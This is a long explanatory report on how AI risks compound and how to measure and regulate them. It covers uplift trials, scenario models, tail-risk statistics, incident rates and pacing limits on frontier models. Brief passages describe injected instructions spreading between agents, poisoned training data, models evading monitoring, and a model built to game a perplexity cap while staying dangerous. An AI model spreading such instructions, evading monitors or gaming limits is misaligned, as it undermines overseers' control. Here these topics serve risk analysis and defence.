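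Tewari's model is theoretical, with no supporting data, and it leaves out competition. In the model, a company that waits can never end up worse off than it started. Mussington's main argument is that waiting can leave a company worse off, because attackers don't wait. The pilot partly addresses this problem, since it builds expertise without committing the organisation.

Waiting can also make later adoption safer. Suppose the organisation in the earlier example, whose risk grows by 20% a year, waits one year, studies other people's failures and then adopts a system that adds 2 units of harm instead of 4. If growth then slows to 5%, its total harm over three years is 41.8 units, less than if it had adopted at once (45.1) or not at all (43.7). If it learns nothing while waiting and the system still adds 4 units, the total is 45.8, the worst of the four results.

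An agency that waits to adopt AI can learn from others only if some of them go first and are honest about what went wrong. If all the agencies wait for one another, none of them learns anything. When a few do go first, those that wait also keep a separate process that a fault in the new system can't reach.

Government security advice favours a slow start for AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's cyber agency wrote with international partners, recommends introducing them in stages and keeping them to low-risk tasks. It advises organisations to plan for "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until standards mature (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). Mussington could accept most of this, since staff can gain experience on low-risk tasks. He would presumably object if the first stage lasted years.

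Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) describes risks for the US government in adopting AI either slowly or quickly. If the government moves slowly now, it may have to automate in a hurry after a crisis, with less time for testing and less bargaining power over suppliers. Moving quickly may build in behaviour that is very hard to change later, and the government may lose its ability to oversee the companies it depends on. Forethought suggests training emergency teams of AI experts whom the government could borrow, which would make a late start less dangerous.

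Dependence can also distort the baseline. Suppose the organisation adopts AI, growth slows to 5%, and after three years its harm is 15.6 units. If it had never adopted AI, the harm would have been 17.3, so the benefit is 1.7 units. But by then the staff who used to do the work have left, so switching the AI off would raise the harm to 25. A manager who used that figure as the baseline would overstate the benefit as 9.4 units.

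## How can compounding risk be measured?

The most direct way to measure what an AI system adds is to give it to some people at random, withhold it from others and compare the results. This works well for one person's use of AI, but risks often compound as people and systems affect one another. To estimate those effects, researchers also use scenario models, statistics on how failures coincide, and records of real incidents.

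### Trials with and without AI

In experiments called uplift studies, researchers randomly assign people to a group that gets the AI or a control group that doesn't. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so the difference between their results estimates the increment, with the control group as the baseline.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of laboratory skills that someone could misuse. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. 77 of them could use the internet and language models without safety filters, and 76 could use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. Because so few people succeeded, the result is compatible with AI having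 cut the success rate by three-quarters, multiplied it by 2.6, or had any effect in between.

Partial progress was more informative, as a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. After seeing the results, the team added an analysis that pooled the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. Small advantages like this can compound within a project. If AI makes each of five steps 1.2 times as likely to succeed, the whole project becomes about 2.5 times as likely to succeed. A large enough trial of the whole project could detect that increase, while five separate trials might each find an effect too small to worry about.

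Tests on a computer can produce very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices answered biology questions or did computer-based tasks. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, one of the laboratory trial's authors explained that models were already beating virologists on written tests when the trial began. The team wanted to know whether a novice could turn that knowledge into laboratory work.

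Results also vary by subject. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues had non-experts plan simulated attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers confirmed a material increase in ability only for radiological weapons.

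Trials go out of date quickly. The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, so its result is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that randomised trials in medicine tested models about 14 months older than those in its reference group of studies.

### When one person's AI affects someone else

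The usual analysis of a trial assumes that giving one participant AI doesn't change another participant's result, which statisticians call the no-interference assumption. Hong and colleagues protected this assumption by having participants work independently and blocking email and messaging. That made the comparison cleaner, but the trial could not show what a team of novices might achieve by sharing what their AI had told them.

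Compounding between participants violates the assumption. In the example of the ten agencies, the shared AI makes one error a year for each agency that uses it, and each error does one unit of harm to every agency on the system. If a researcher gives the AI to five agencies chosen at random, those five suffer 5 units each and the others suffer none. The researcher multiplies the difference by ten and predicts 50 units of harm if all ten adopt it. The true figure is 100, because each agency would then suffer 10 units.

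The trial could even miss the harm entirely if the errors also reach agencies without the AI through the other agencies' reports. All ten agencies would then suffer 5 units of harm each, so the trial would show no difference between the groups even though the AI is causing 50 units of harm.

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had worked on uplift studies and found that this kind of spillover was a recurring worry. It is especially likely in classrooms, laboratories and workplaces, where people talk to each other. A short, closely supervised trial reduces the problem but resembles real use less.

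Control groups can also get AI help directly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for safety tests, warns that participants may use a chatbot after hours or read AI-written answers in a search engine. In the laboratory trial, only 4 of the 76 people in the control group reported using AI, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. But as AI becomes part of ordinary software, a control group without AI will be harder to find. Later trials may find smaller increments because their baseline has risen.

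One remedy is to randomise whole groups instead of individuals. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the way people affect one another. With twenty separate networks of ten agencies each, a researcher could give the AI to every agency in ten networks and to none in the other ten. The harm would be 100 units in each network with AI and zero in the others, so comparing them would correctly measure the AI's effect.

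Researchers can find the shape of the curve by varying the share of people treated in each group. In a French experiment published in 2013, the economist Bruno Crépon and colleagues offered job-search help to different shares of young graduates in 235 local areas, from none to all. Some of the people who got help found work at the expense of those who didn't, so comparing the two within one area would have overstated the benefit. Applied to the networks of agencies, the same design would measure 1 unit of harm with one agency on the system, 25 with five and 100 with ten.

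However, this requires many groups that don't affect one another. A country has only one network of intelligence agencies, and most cyberattacks can cross any boundary between groups. An expert in the study by Paskov and colleagues suggested using staggered product launches as natural experiments. These experiments are inexpensive, but a criminal who gets a new model in one region can use it against victims in another.

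A trial can also measure the interaction effect of two tools by assigning people to four groups: neither tool, the first, the second, or both. But *Principles and Guidelines* notes that testing an interaction takes about four times as many participants as testing a single effect. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, which means many of them would be too small to test an interaction.

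Even a perfect trial of individuals would not show how much society's risk would rise. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists how likely people were to cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median estimate was 0.3% if a future trial found that 5% of novices with AI succeeded at the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% succeeded, and 1.3% if 50% did. A fivefold rise in the success rate, from 5% to 25%, roughly doubled the estimated risk, presumably because much of that risk has nothing to do with novices using AI. These estimates are opinions, and before seeing the laboratory trial's results, the same group had expected 27% of the novices with AI to succeed.

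### Building a scenario from its parts

Nobody can run a trial of a real cyberattack on a power company. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by Murray and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI, instead breaks an attack into parts that experts can estimate. It has six steps:

1. Choose a scenario by deciding who attacks, whom they attack and how. The paper's categories allow 560 combinations for cyberattacks, so its developers select a few that represent the rest.
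2. Break the scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the stages that must succeed, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate each part without AI, using past cases and statistics.
4. Choose measurements of AI ability, mainly benchmark tests, that bear on each part.
5. Ask experts to estimate each part again for an attacker whose AI can solve test problems up to a given difficulty. They give a best guess and a range, discuss their reasons and then revise.
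6. Run a simulation that repeatedly draws a value for each part from the experts' ranges and calculates the total damage.

A simplified example with invented numbers compares the results with and without AI:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of reaching valuable files | 50% | 60% |
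| Chance that the victim pays | 40% | 40% |
| Damage per successful attack | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected damage each year | $4 million | $13 million |

No part rises by more than 50%, but the total more than triples because the parts are multiplied together. The simulation would replace these single figures with ranges and show how likely the damage is to exceed, say, $20 million.

To test whether an expert reviewer was checking the figures, the developers gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was only one person, and the figures were for attacks without AI, which can be compared with past cases. An expert may find it much harder to notice a wrong estimate of what AI will add. A planted error is also easier to catch than a mistaken assumption that most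 experts share.

The link between benchmarks and real attacks is another weak point. Strong results on written tests did not lead to clear success in the biology laboratory, and something similar could happen with hacking. The developers also tried replacing the human experts with five experts simulated by a language model. The answers were consistent, but the simulated experts may well all share the model's errors.

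Critics' more basic objection is that attackers and defenders respond to each other. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals may join in, and victims with large losses may then spend more on security. In the example, doubling the number of groups would raise the damage with AI from $13 million to $26 million. If defenders then halved the attackers' chance of getting in, the damage would return to $13 million. A model with a fixed number of attackers leaves out both changes, so its estimate could be too low or too high.

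The paper acknowledges part of this problem. It doesn't model the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although it says the two are likely to rise together. Leaving out such a link can distort even the average. Suppose the number of groups is equally likely to be 50 or 150, each group makes ten attempts a year, and the success rate is equally likely to be 2% or 6%. If the number of groups and the success rate are independent, the average is 40 successful attacks a year. If the higher success rate always occurs with the larger number of groups, the average is 50.

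One alternative to a detailed model is to show experts the AI and ask them directly how much damage it will cause. They could allow for criminals' and defenders' reactions without writing equations. But two experts might have different scenarios in mind, and nobody could see which assumption they disagreed about. Using both methods seems best, since a large gap between the answers would suggest that the detailed model had left something out.

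### The same average with a worse worst case

Dependence matters even more for tail risk. Suppose each of ten agencies has a 1% chance every year of a failure that costs $10 million. The average total loss is $1 million a year, however the failures are linked. The average loss in the worst 1% of years is very different:

| How the failures are linked | Average year | Worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|
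| Independent | $1 million | $14 million |
| About half come from a fault that hits all ten | $1 million | $56 million |
| All ten always fail together | $1 million | $100 million |

Each agency's own records would look the same in all three cases, so someone has to estimate the link separately. Measured agreement between AI models is one possible source of evidence.

Statisticians often describe such links with a copula, a mathematical rule that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one. An analyst first estimates how often each system has a bad day, then chooses a copula that determines how often the bad days coincide. The analyst can then change the dependence without changing each system's own risk, as in the table.

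The wrong choice of copula can understate the risk of joint failure. The Gaussian copula, the most familiar kind, links systems as a joint bell curve would. If its correlation is 0.5 and one system is having one of its worst 1% of days, a second system has about a 13% chance of having one too. For the worst 0.1% of days, the chance is only about 5%, and it keeps shrinking as the days get rarer. But a shared software fault may be the main cause of the very worst days, which would make joint failure more likely on those days. An analyst who fitted a Gaussian copula to ordinary days could therefore conclude that a joint disaster was almost impossible.

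Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, applies these methods to an imaginary delivery business. It forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. In a simulation with a Gaussian copula, using AI at all three stages gave these results, in arbitrary units of cost or time:

| | No AI | AI at every stage |
|---|---|---|
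| Average | 12.97 | 11.83 |
| Chance of exceeding 30 | 17% | 5% |
| Level that 95% of outcomes stay below | 42.84 | 30.58 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 50.45 | 63.09 |

Three of the four measures improved, and only the last, expected shortfall, showed that the worst outcomes had become worse. The third, which banks call value at risk, did not show this because it does not measure how bad outcomes are beyond the 95th percentile.

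These results illustrate the method but are not evidence about AI, because Perrier assumed that the AI would usually do better and occasionally fail badly. In a second simulation, where a minor fault could lead to a major one, AI raised both the average and the expected shortfall. The two simulations give different results for whether AI helps under ordinary conditions, so an analyst would need real data to choose between them.

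Since there is little data on AI failures, Perrier suggests using "lookalike distributions" borrowed from similar hazards. An analyst might start with failure records for older warehouse robots, add a small chance of an extreme failure and revise the figures as the AI is used. This works well for common faults, but it is very slow to correct mistaken estimates of rare ones. After 1,000 days without a disaster, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3% a day, or about one a year. Failure records for older robots are also a poor guide to a fault that reaches every warehouse in the same software update.

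### Incidents per what?

Researchers can count incidents once AI is in use, but Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that these counts mean little unless we also know how many chances there were for harm. If reported incidents double in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, or people may be using it twice as much or reporting problems more often.

Miles driven are an obvious denominator for driverless cars, which is why Waymo could report injury crashes per million miles. Deepfakes have no obvious denominator. One could count harms per fake video made or per person who saw one, but nobody knows either total. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but employers don't have to disclose how many hiring decisions AI influenced.

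Hospitals have several possible denominators. Suppose AI contributes to 10 injuries in a year (the numbers are invented):

| Denominator | Number | Injuries per million |
|---|---|---|
| Every output from an AI system | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Every decision a clinician made with AI advice | 50,000 | 200 |
| Every patient visit where AI was active | 20,000 | 500 |

All three rates are correct. The first makes the AI look safest, partly because it counts outputs that no clinician saw. Santoro points out that most hospital records don't yet identify decisions made with AI advice, although better record-keeping could fix that. Even then, a rate alone wouldn't show that the AI caused the injuries. That would require a comparison with similar patients treated without it.

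Compounding adds a further difficulty because it makes the rate itself change with use. On the agencies' shared system, the rate would climb from 1 unit of harm per agency when one agency uses it to 10 when ten do. A rate that rises with use is therefore a useful sign of compounding, unless reporting has also improved over the same period.

Counting incidents also requires care. If one faulty update misleads a hundred offices, a database might record one incident, which hides the size of the failure, or a hundred, which hides their common cause. Analysts need both numbers to estimate how often failures coincide.

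### What still escapes measurement

No current method gives a reliable estimate of the chance that many organisations will fail together in a way that has never happened before. Incident records contain no examples, and a trial would need many separate copies of the whole network. A scenario model can include such a failure only if someone thinks of it, and the six-step method's developers admit that they tend to choose familiar scenarios. They also say it probably underestimates risk when rare losses are extremely large, and recommend modelling those losses separately.

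Slow harms are nearly as difficult to measure. The six-step method isn't meant to cover damage that spreads gradually through society, such as disruption to the labour market. An eight-week trial could also miss it, and by the time the harm was visible, everyone might be using AI, leaving no comparison group.

Newer monitoring systems don't necessarily solve this. *CENTRY* would continually estimate the risks from a deployed system's data, hardware and models, and add them together. It would divide any interaction between the three among them, and it treats interactions with other AI systems as an optional extension. Dividing an interaction this way can mislead people who act on the result. The wine and the sleeping pill cause 10 units of harm together and 1 unit each alone. A monitor might assign 5 units to each, but taking away the pill would reduce the harm by 9 units.

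The most useful missing number may be how often an AI error in one organisation causes harm in another. Laboratory work on the spread of injected instructions gives a rough idea for one kind of attack, under conditions that favoured the attacker. There seems to be no public data on how often everyday mistakes do this, such as a wrong summary that one agency passes to nine others.

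## What should policy do if risks compound?

The right rule depends on how a risk compounds. Splitting up a database can help when one office's database holds too much, but it won't help a hundred offices that all follow the same wrong advice. A second supplier might help those offices, but not the one with too much in its database. Each measure also means giving up something useful, and governments have to decide how much to give up before anyone has measured most of the risks.

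### Keeping facts and agents apart

Limits on combining data can reduce the risk from information aggregation. In the earlier example, 100 documents contained about five pairs that revealed something neither document did alone. If an organisation gives ten documents to each of ten AI assistants that share nothing, each assistant can compare only 45 pairs. Together they can compare 450 pairs instead of 4,950, so the expected number of revealing pairs they could find falls from about five to less than 0.5.

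By the same arithmetic, the division also hides 91% of useful pairs, such as two invoices that together expose a fraud. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 criticised American agencies for failing to share what they separately knew. A sensible limit would therefore separate records that there is no good reason to combine, such as staff medical files and customer complaints, and keep investigators' records together.

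European data protection law already has a limit of this kind. An organisation that collects personal data for one purpose generally may not reuse it for an incompatible one. This rule restrains an employer or a hospital, but it does little to stop a stalker whose agent searches public web pages. AI companies could refuse to compile dossiers on private individuals, although Lermen and colleagues doubted that companies can recognise such requests. A strict refusal would also hinder journalists.

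Separation also limits attacks that spread between agents. If 1,000 agents can write to the same shared folder, one self-copying instruction might reach all of them. If the company divides them into 20 groups of 50 that share no files with each other, an instruction that starts in one group can reach at most 50 agents. But agents then can't build on another group's work, and staff who find this annoying may copy files between groups by hand, which gives the instruction a way to spread again.

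Narrow permissions reduce the damage each compromised agent can do. Human review is more practical when it is limited to actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking everything would take 100 minutes, and most people would soon start approving actions without reading them. If only ten are hard to undo, checking those takes five minutes. This works only if the other 190 really are reversible, so somebody has to keep backups and test them.

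None of this protects against poisoned training data if every agent runs on the same model. To guard against that and against correlated error, an organisation needs a second model that fails on different occasions.

### When is a less accurate system worth having?

The second-best system is by definition less accurate, so diversity usually means accepting more mistakes. Suppose ten agencies judge the same question. The better AI is wrong 10% of the time and the other 15%, and their errors are independent. Every agency follows its AI:

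| | All ten use the better AI | Five use each AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agencies in error | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Chance that all ten are wrong | 10% | 1.5% |
| Expected harm, if each error does one unit | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Expected harm, if harm is the square of the number of errors | 10 | 7 |

With diversity, there are 25% more errors. That increase is worth accepting if errors that coincide are much worse than errors that don't, but not if each error does its damage separately, as when a chatbot gives ten strangers the wrong opening hours.

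The benefit of using two systems also depends on how independent they are. In the last row, it disappears once the correlation between their errors reaches about 0.56. The nine models that Kohli tested had an average correlation of 0.39, at which the mixed arrangement would cause about 9 units of harm instead of 10. The three forecasting models that Spiro tested had a correlation of 0.77, which would raise the harm to about 11 units. A buyer should therefore test both systems on the same difficult cases before paying for the second one, even if it comes from a different company.

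Regulators can't judge concentration unless they know which organisations use which AI systems. In the earlier example, where harm was the square of the number of agencies sharing a system, ten agencies on one system caused 100 units of harm. Splitting them evenly between two systems would reduce that to 50, and giving each agency its own system would reduce it to 10. Competition authorities measure market concentration in a similar way, by adding up the squares of companies' market shares. If organisations had to report their AI suppliers, a regulator could calculate a similar index for hospitals or intelligence agencies.

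Such reports would have to name the underlying model, because ten products with different brands may all run on the same one. They would also need protection, since a list of which model each power company uses would be useful to an attacker.

People can also provide a different opinion, provided they decide before they see the AI's answer. An office that handles 10,000 cases a year could have staff judge a random 500 from scratch. If the AI has a fault that affects 1% of cases, there is a 99% chance that the sample will include at least one affected case. Staff may miss the fault too, and their time costs money, but they will keep the skills the office would need if it had to switch the AI off.

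### A cap on the total

To prevent risk creep, policy should set a fixed baseline date and limit the total increase in risk since then. In the example of two companies taking turns, expected harm was 14 units at the end of 2023 and each release added 2. A cap of 20 units, 6 above the baseline, would allow three releases and block the fourth, however little risk it added relative to the third.

The hard part is deciding who gets the available room. If it is first come, first served, the first company gets two of the three places, and a careful company that arrives later gets none. The European Union handles a similar problem with carbon dioxide by capping emissions from power stations and factories and letting companies trade permits under the cap. But inspectors can measure carbon dioxide, while the expected harm from an AI model is an estimate, and each company would have a strong reason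 to produce a low one.

A modest version would require every risk report to give the total risk added since the fixed date alongside the latest increment. A release that took the total past the cap would then need approval from a regulator, not only from the company. The cap should also allow for improvements in defence. If software makers fix enough flaws to reduce the expected harm from hacking by 4 units, companies could release more capable models without exceeding the original cap.

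### Who has to prove what?

Some people think governments should have evidence of incremental risk before they make new rules. Casado (2024) argued this in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, written for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He wanted governments to depart from existing regulation only once they understood how the risks of AI differed from those of existing computer systems.

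His best argument is the record of false alarms. Many people had thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, but companies had since run much more powerful models for years with little effect on security threats. Deepfakes had not swung the 2024 presidential election. Decades of law already applied to computer systems, and some proposed security rules, such as mandatory backdoors in encryption, might have made everyone less safe. Rules based on mistaken fears also harm people, though the harm is harder to see than that of an attack.

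Casado never says how much evidence would be enough or who should produce it, and this is the weakest point in his argument. AI companies hold most of the relevant data, so a company could benefit from a lack of evidence it helped create. He also defines marginal risk as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. Under that definition, an AI that tripled ordinary fraud might pose no marginal risk, because fraud is not new, though the whole increase would count under the counterfactual definition.

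OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* makes a related argument but limits it by capability. The company wants minimal additional regulation for AI about as capable as the systems that existed when it wrote the document, and treats superintelligence as a different case. Under this approach, someone still has to notice when a system has moved from the first category to the second.

Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé take the opposing view in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a December 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site. They argue that a government that waits for proof will often act too late. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers can either act on limited information or wait for conclusive data that may arrive after the harm. Meanwhile, the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025.

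Compounding makes delay much more harmful. Suppose a harm starts at 1 unit a month and doubles every three months, and nobody can distinguish it from ordinary variation until it passes 20 units a month, which takes 13 months. If a new rule then takes a year to write and enforce, the harm will be about 320 units a month by then. If the harm instead grew by 1 unit each month, it would take 19 months to reach 20 units a month, and a year later it would be only 32.

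But no one can tell from the early figures which kind of growth it is. A harm that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 units may reach 320, or it may level off at 5. Someone who treats a lack of evidence as what a compounding risk would produce can defend any rule, which was the problem with the government's mosaic argument. People who want early rules should therefore say in advance what data would persuade them that the harm had levelled off, and the rules should expire unless lawmakers renew them.

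The amount of evidence a government needs should also depend on the cost of the measure. A rule is worth having, on average, if:

probability that it prevents the harm > cost of the rule / size of the harm

A reporting requirement that costs $1 million is justified if it has at least a 1% chance of preventing a $100 million loss. A ban that costs $50 million would need a 50% chance. Reporting also produces some of the evidence that Casado wants, so the two sides have less reason to disagree about reporting than about bans.

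Régis and colleagues describe a guide from the Canadian AI institute Mila that recommends reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harms can spread and keeping the ability to change course, because these measures can help even when nobody knows the probabilities. For example, separating agents limits an outbreak whether the chance of one is 1% or 20%, although a company still has to decide how much inconvenience that protection is worth.

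### What existing rules cover

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The risk must be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities and significantly affect the European market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of its effects on health, safety, fundamental rights and the like. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies that build on the model and their customers.

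This definition covers one poisoned model that many companies use. It fits risk creep less well, because it applies to one model at a time, and ten models that each add a little risk might all fall outside it. It also covers some risks that don't compound. A model that harmed one in every million users would do harm in proportion to its use, but the total harm could still be significant for Europe as a whole if enough people used it.

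The Act also contains a moving baseline. A model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, so it could stop qualifying because others had improved. The Act partly corrects for this by presuming that a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That threshold is fixed until the European Commission changes it, but efficient training methods may let a dangerous model stay below it.

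In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how developers can comply. The Code includes "compounding or cascading" effects among the features that can make a risk systemic, and it lists interactions with other AI systems as a possible source of risk. It also lets a developer do less testing if a new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The reference model must generally have been fully assessed and found to pose acceptable risk, and the developer must know enough about it to make the comparison.

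Under the Code, the comparison is with a model that someone has found to be acceptably safe, whereas company policies that allow weaker safeguards when a competitor has them may use the model with the weakest safeguards on the market. Requiring a full assessment of the reference model should also prevent a long chain of models, each slightly less safe than the last. But two models that are each acceptable alone may still be unacceptable in combination, as the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest.

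Financial supervisors have worried about shared models for longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to assess the risk from their models both individually and together. The guidance cited common data, assumptions and methods as factors that could make several models fail at once. But it covered only the models within each bank, so a bank could comply fully without learning that its competitors relied on the same supplier.

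In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, warned that banks' dependence on a few AI suppliers, and the similar decisions their models might make, could threaten the financial system. A follow-up report in October 2025 found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these risks.

European law gives supervisors some of the data they need. Since January 2025, banks and insurers have had to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. In November 2025, supervisors used these registers to name 19 suppliers as critical to the financial sector, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. European authorities now oversee these suppliers directly. An intelligence service could keep a similar register in secret.

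A register can also show when backup plans that would work individually would fail if used at the same time. Suppose 100 banks depend on one AI supplier, and each plans to switch to the same second supplier in an emergency. Each plan works if only one bank has to switch. But if the first supplier fails and the second has room for only 20 new customers, 80 of the plans fail. Regulators already test how banks would cope with a shared scenario, such as a deep recession, and could add the loss of a widely used model to these tests.

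### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes something similar for insurance. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. Carpenter suggests that it run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks, so that officials can learn roughly what a catastrophe would cost before one happens.

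The main advantage for compounding risk is that every insurer would estimate its losses from the same event, so a regulator could add them up. Suppose a malicious update disables a popular AI agent, along with the businesses that depend on it, for a week. One insurer checks its policies and finds that it would owe $200 million, which it could pay. If 30 insurers report the same figure, the total is $6 billion. The regulator could then check whether they were all relying on the same few reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, to cover part of it.

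In this exercise, an insurer can estimate the size of the loss much better than its probability, because past claims include no disaster of this kind. At a probability of 1% a year, the expected loss would be $60 million a year, and at 0.1% it would be $6 million. Insured losses also leave out harm that no policy covers, such as a general loss of trust in hospitals, and any harm to people who can't afford insurance.

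In the same magazine, *AI Frontiers*, Gabriel Weil argues that AI developers should have to buy liability insurance, because insurers would then risk their own money on their assessments of the risk. This should make them more careful than an auditor whom the developer pays. But an insurer can lose only what it owns. If it has $5 billion, a disaster that costs $50 billion is no worse for it than one that costs $5 billion, so it has little reason to charge extra for the difference. So a government would still need its own estimate of the largest losses.

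### Limits on the level and limits on the step

In late 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed different ways to slow their industry. OpenAI's leaders favour limits on model capability, while Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, has proposed a waiting period after each model before work starts on the next. Both proposals respond to recursive self-improvement, a type of compounding in which AI helps to build better AI. METR had published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

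OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a measure for the first approach. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed comparing developers' models by how well they do this on a measure called perplexity:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next, and the average in the exponent is the pretraining loss. If a model always gives the right token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Better models have lower perplexity. Developers would agree on a minimum perplexity and promise not to go below it until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

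OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea of limiting how much smarter than people AI can get on 30 November. Under their proposal, the limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

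Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but objected to basing a limit on the measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Much of a modern model's ability comes from that stage.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 points on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses, although their scores were 22 points apart.

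Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make a model's score look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which a developer could surely build. It would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, so it could stay within the limit and still be dangerous.

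He also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce a model with aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and, according to 凤凰网, has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

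These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but OpenAI had not proposed doing so. Pachocki wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues list four problems that he had already acknowledged, including the omission of progress outside pretraining. They conclude that simply banning lower perplexity for a few months would help, but less than other proposals for slowing down. A limit based on several measures would be harder to cheat, but it would also give companies more to dispute.

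In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Amodei's second essay proposed five principles for a federal law, including a "speed limit" on self-improvement. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

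An invented example shows how these limits differ. Suppose each new model is 1.5 times as capable as the last and takes 60 days to build, and all work on the next model stops during the wait. If growth is smooth, capability compared with today's would be:

| Rule | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 12 times | 139 times |
| 14-day wait | 7.4 times | 55 times |
| 90-day wait | 2.7 times | 7.2 times |
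| Level limit of 3 | at most 3 times | at most 3 times |

The waits only delay the higher levels, while the level limit stops progress at 3 until developers show that they can go further safely. The table also overstates the effect of the waits, because Anthropic's rule stops the newest model from helping with research but lets people and older models continue. A waiting period also does not limit how much more capable each model is than the last. If the 14-day wait led the company to make each model 1.8 times as capable as the last instead of 1.5, capability would rise 18-fold in a year, more than it would with no limit.

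A true limit on the size of each step would have a different advantage, which is that nobody would have to know in advance where the danger begins. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at some unknown level of capability, like the load that trips the kitchen circuit. A level limit is safe only if it is set below that level. Under a step limit, a developer that moves up 2 points at a time will overshoot the dangerous level by at most 2 points when it first passes it. But the developer must then notice the change and be able to go back, which is impossible once it has published the model's weights.

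A limit on the size of each step lets small steps add up to any total, and a limit on the overall level permits one huge jump from well below it, so combining the two would be safer than using either alone. Assessing risks before each step would also help. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei wants companies to do this every time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally. But these limits apply to what a model can do, not to how many people use it. If a hundred offices rely on the same model, they can all be wrong on the same day, even if the model is well below the limit.

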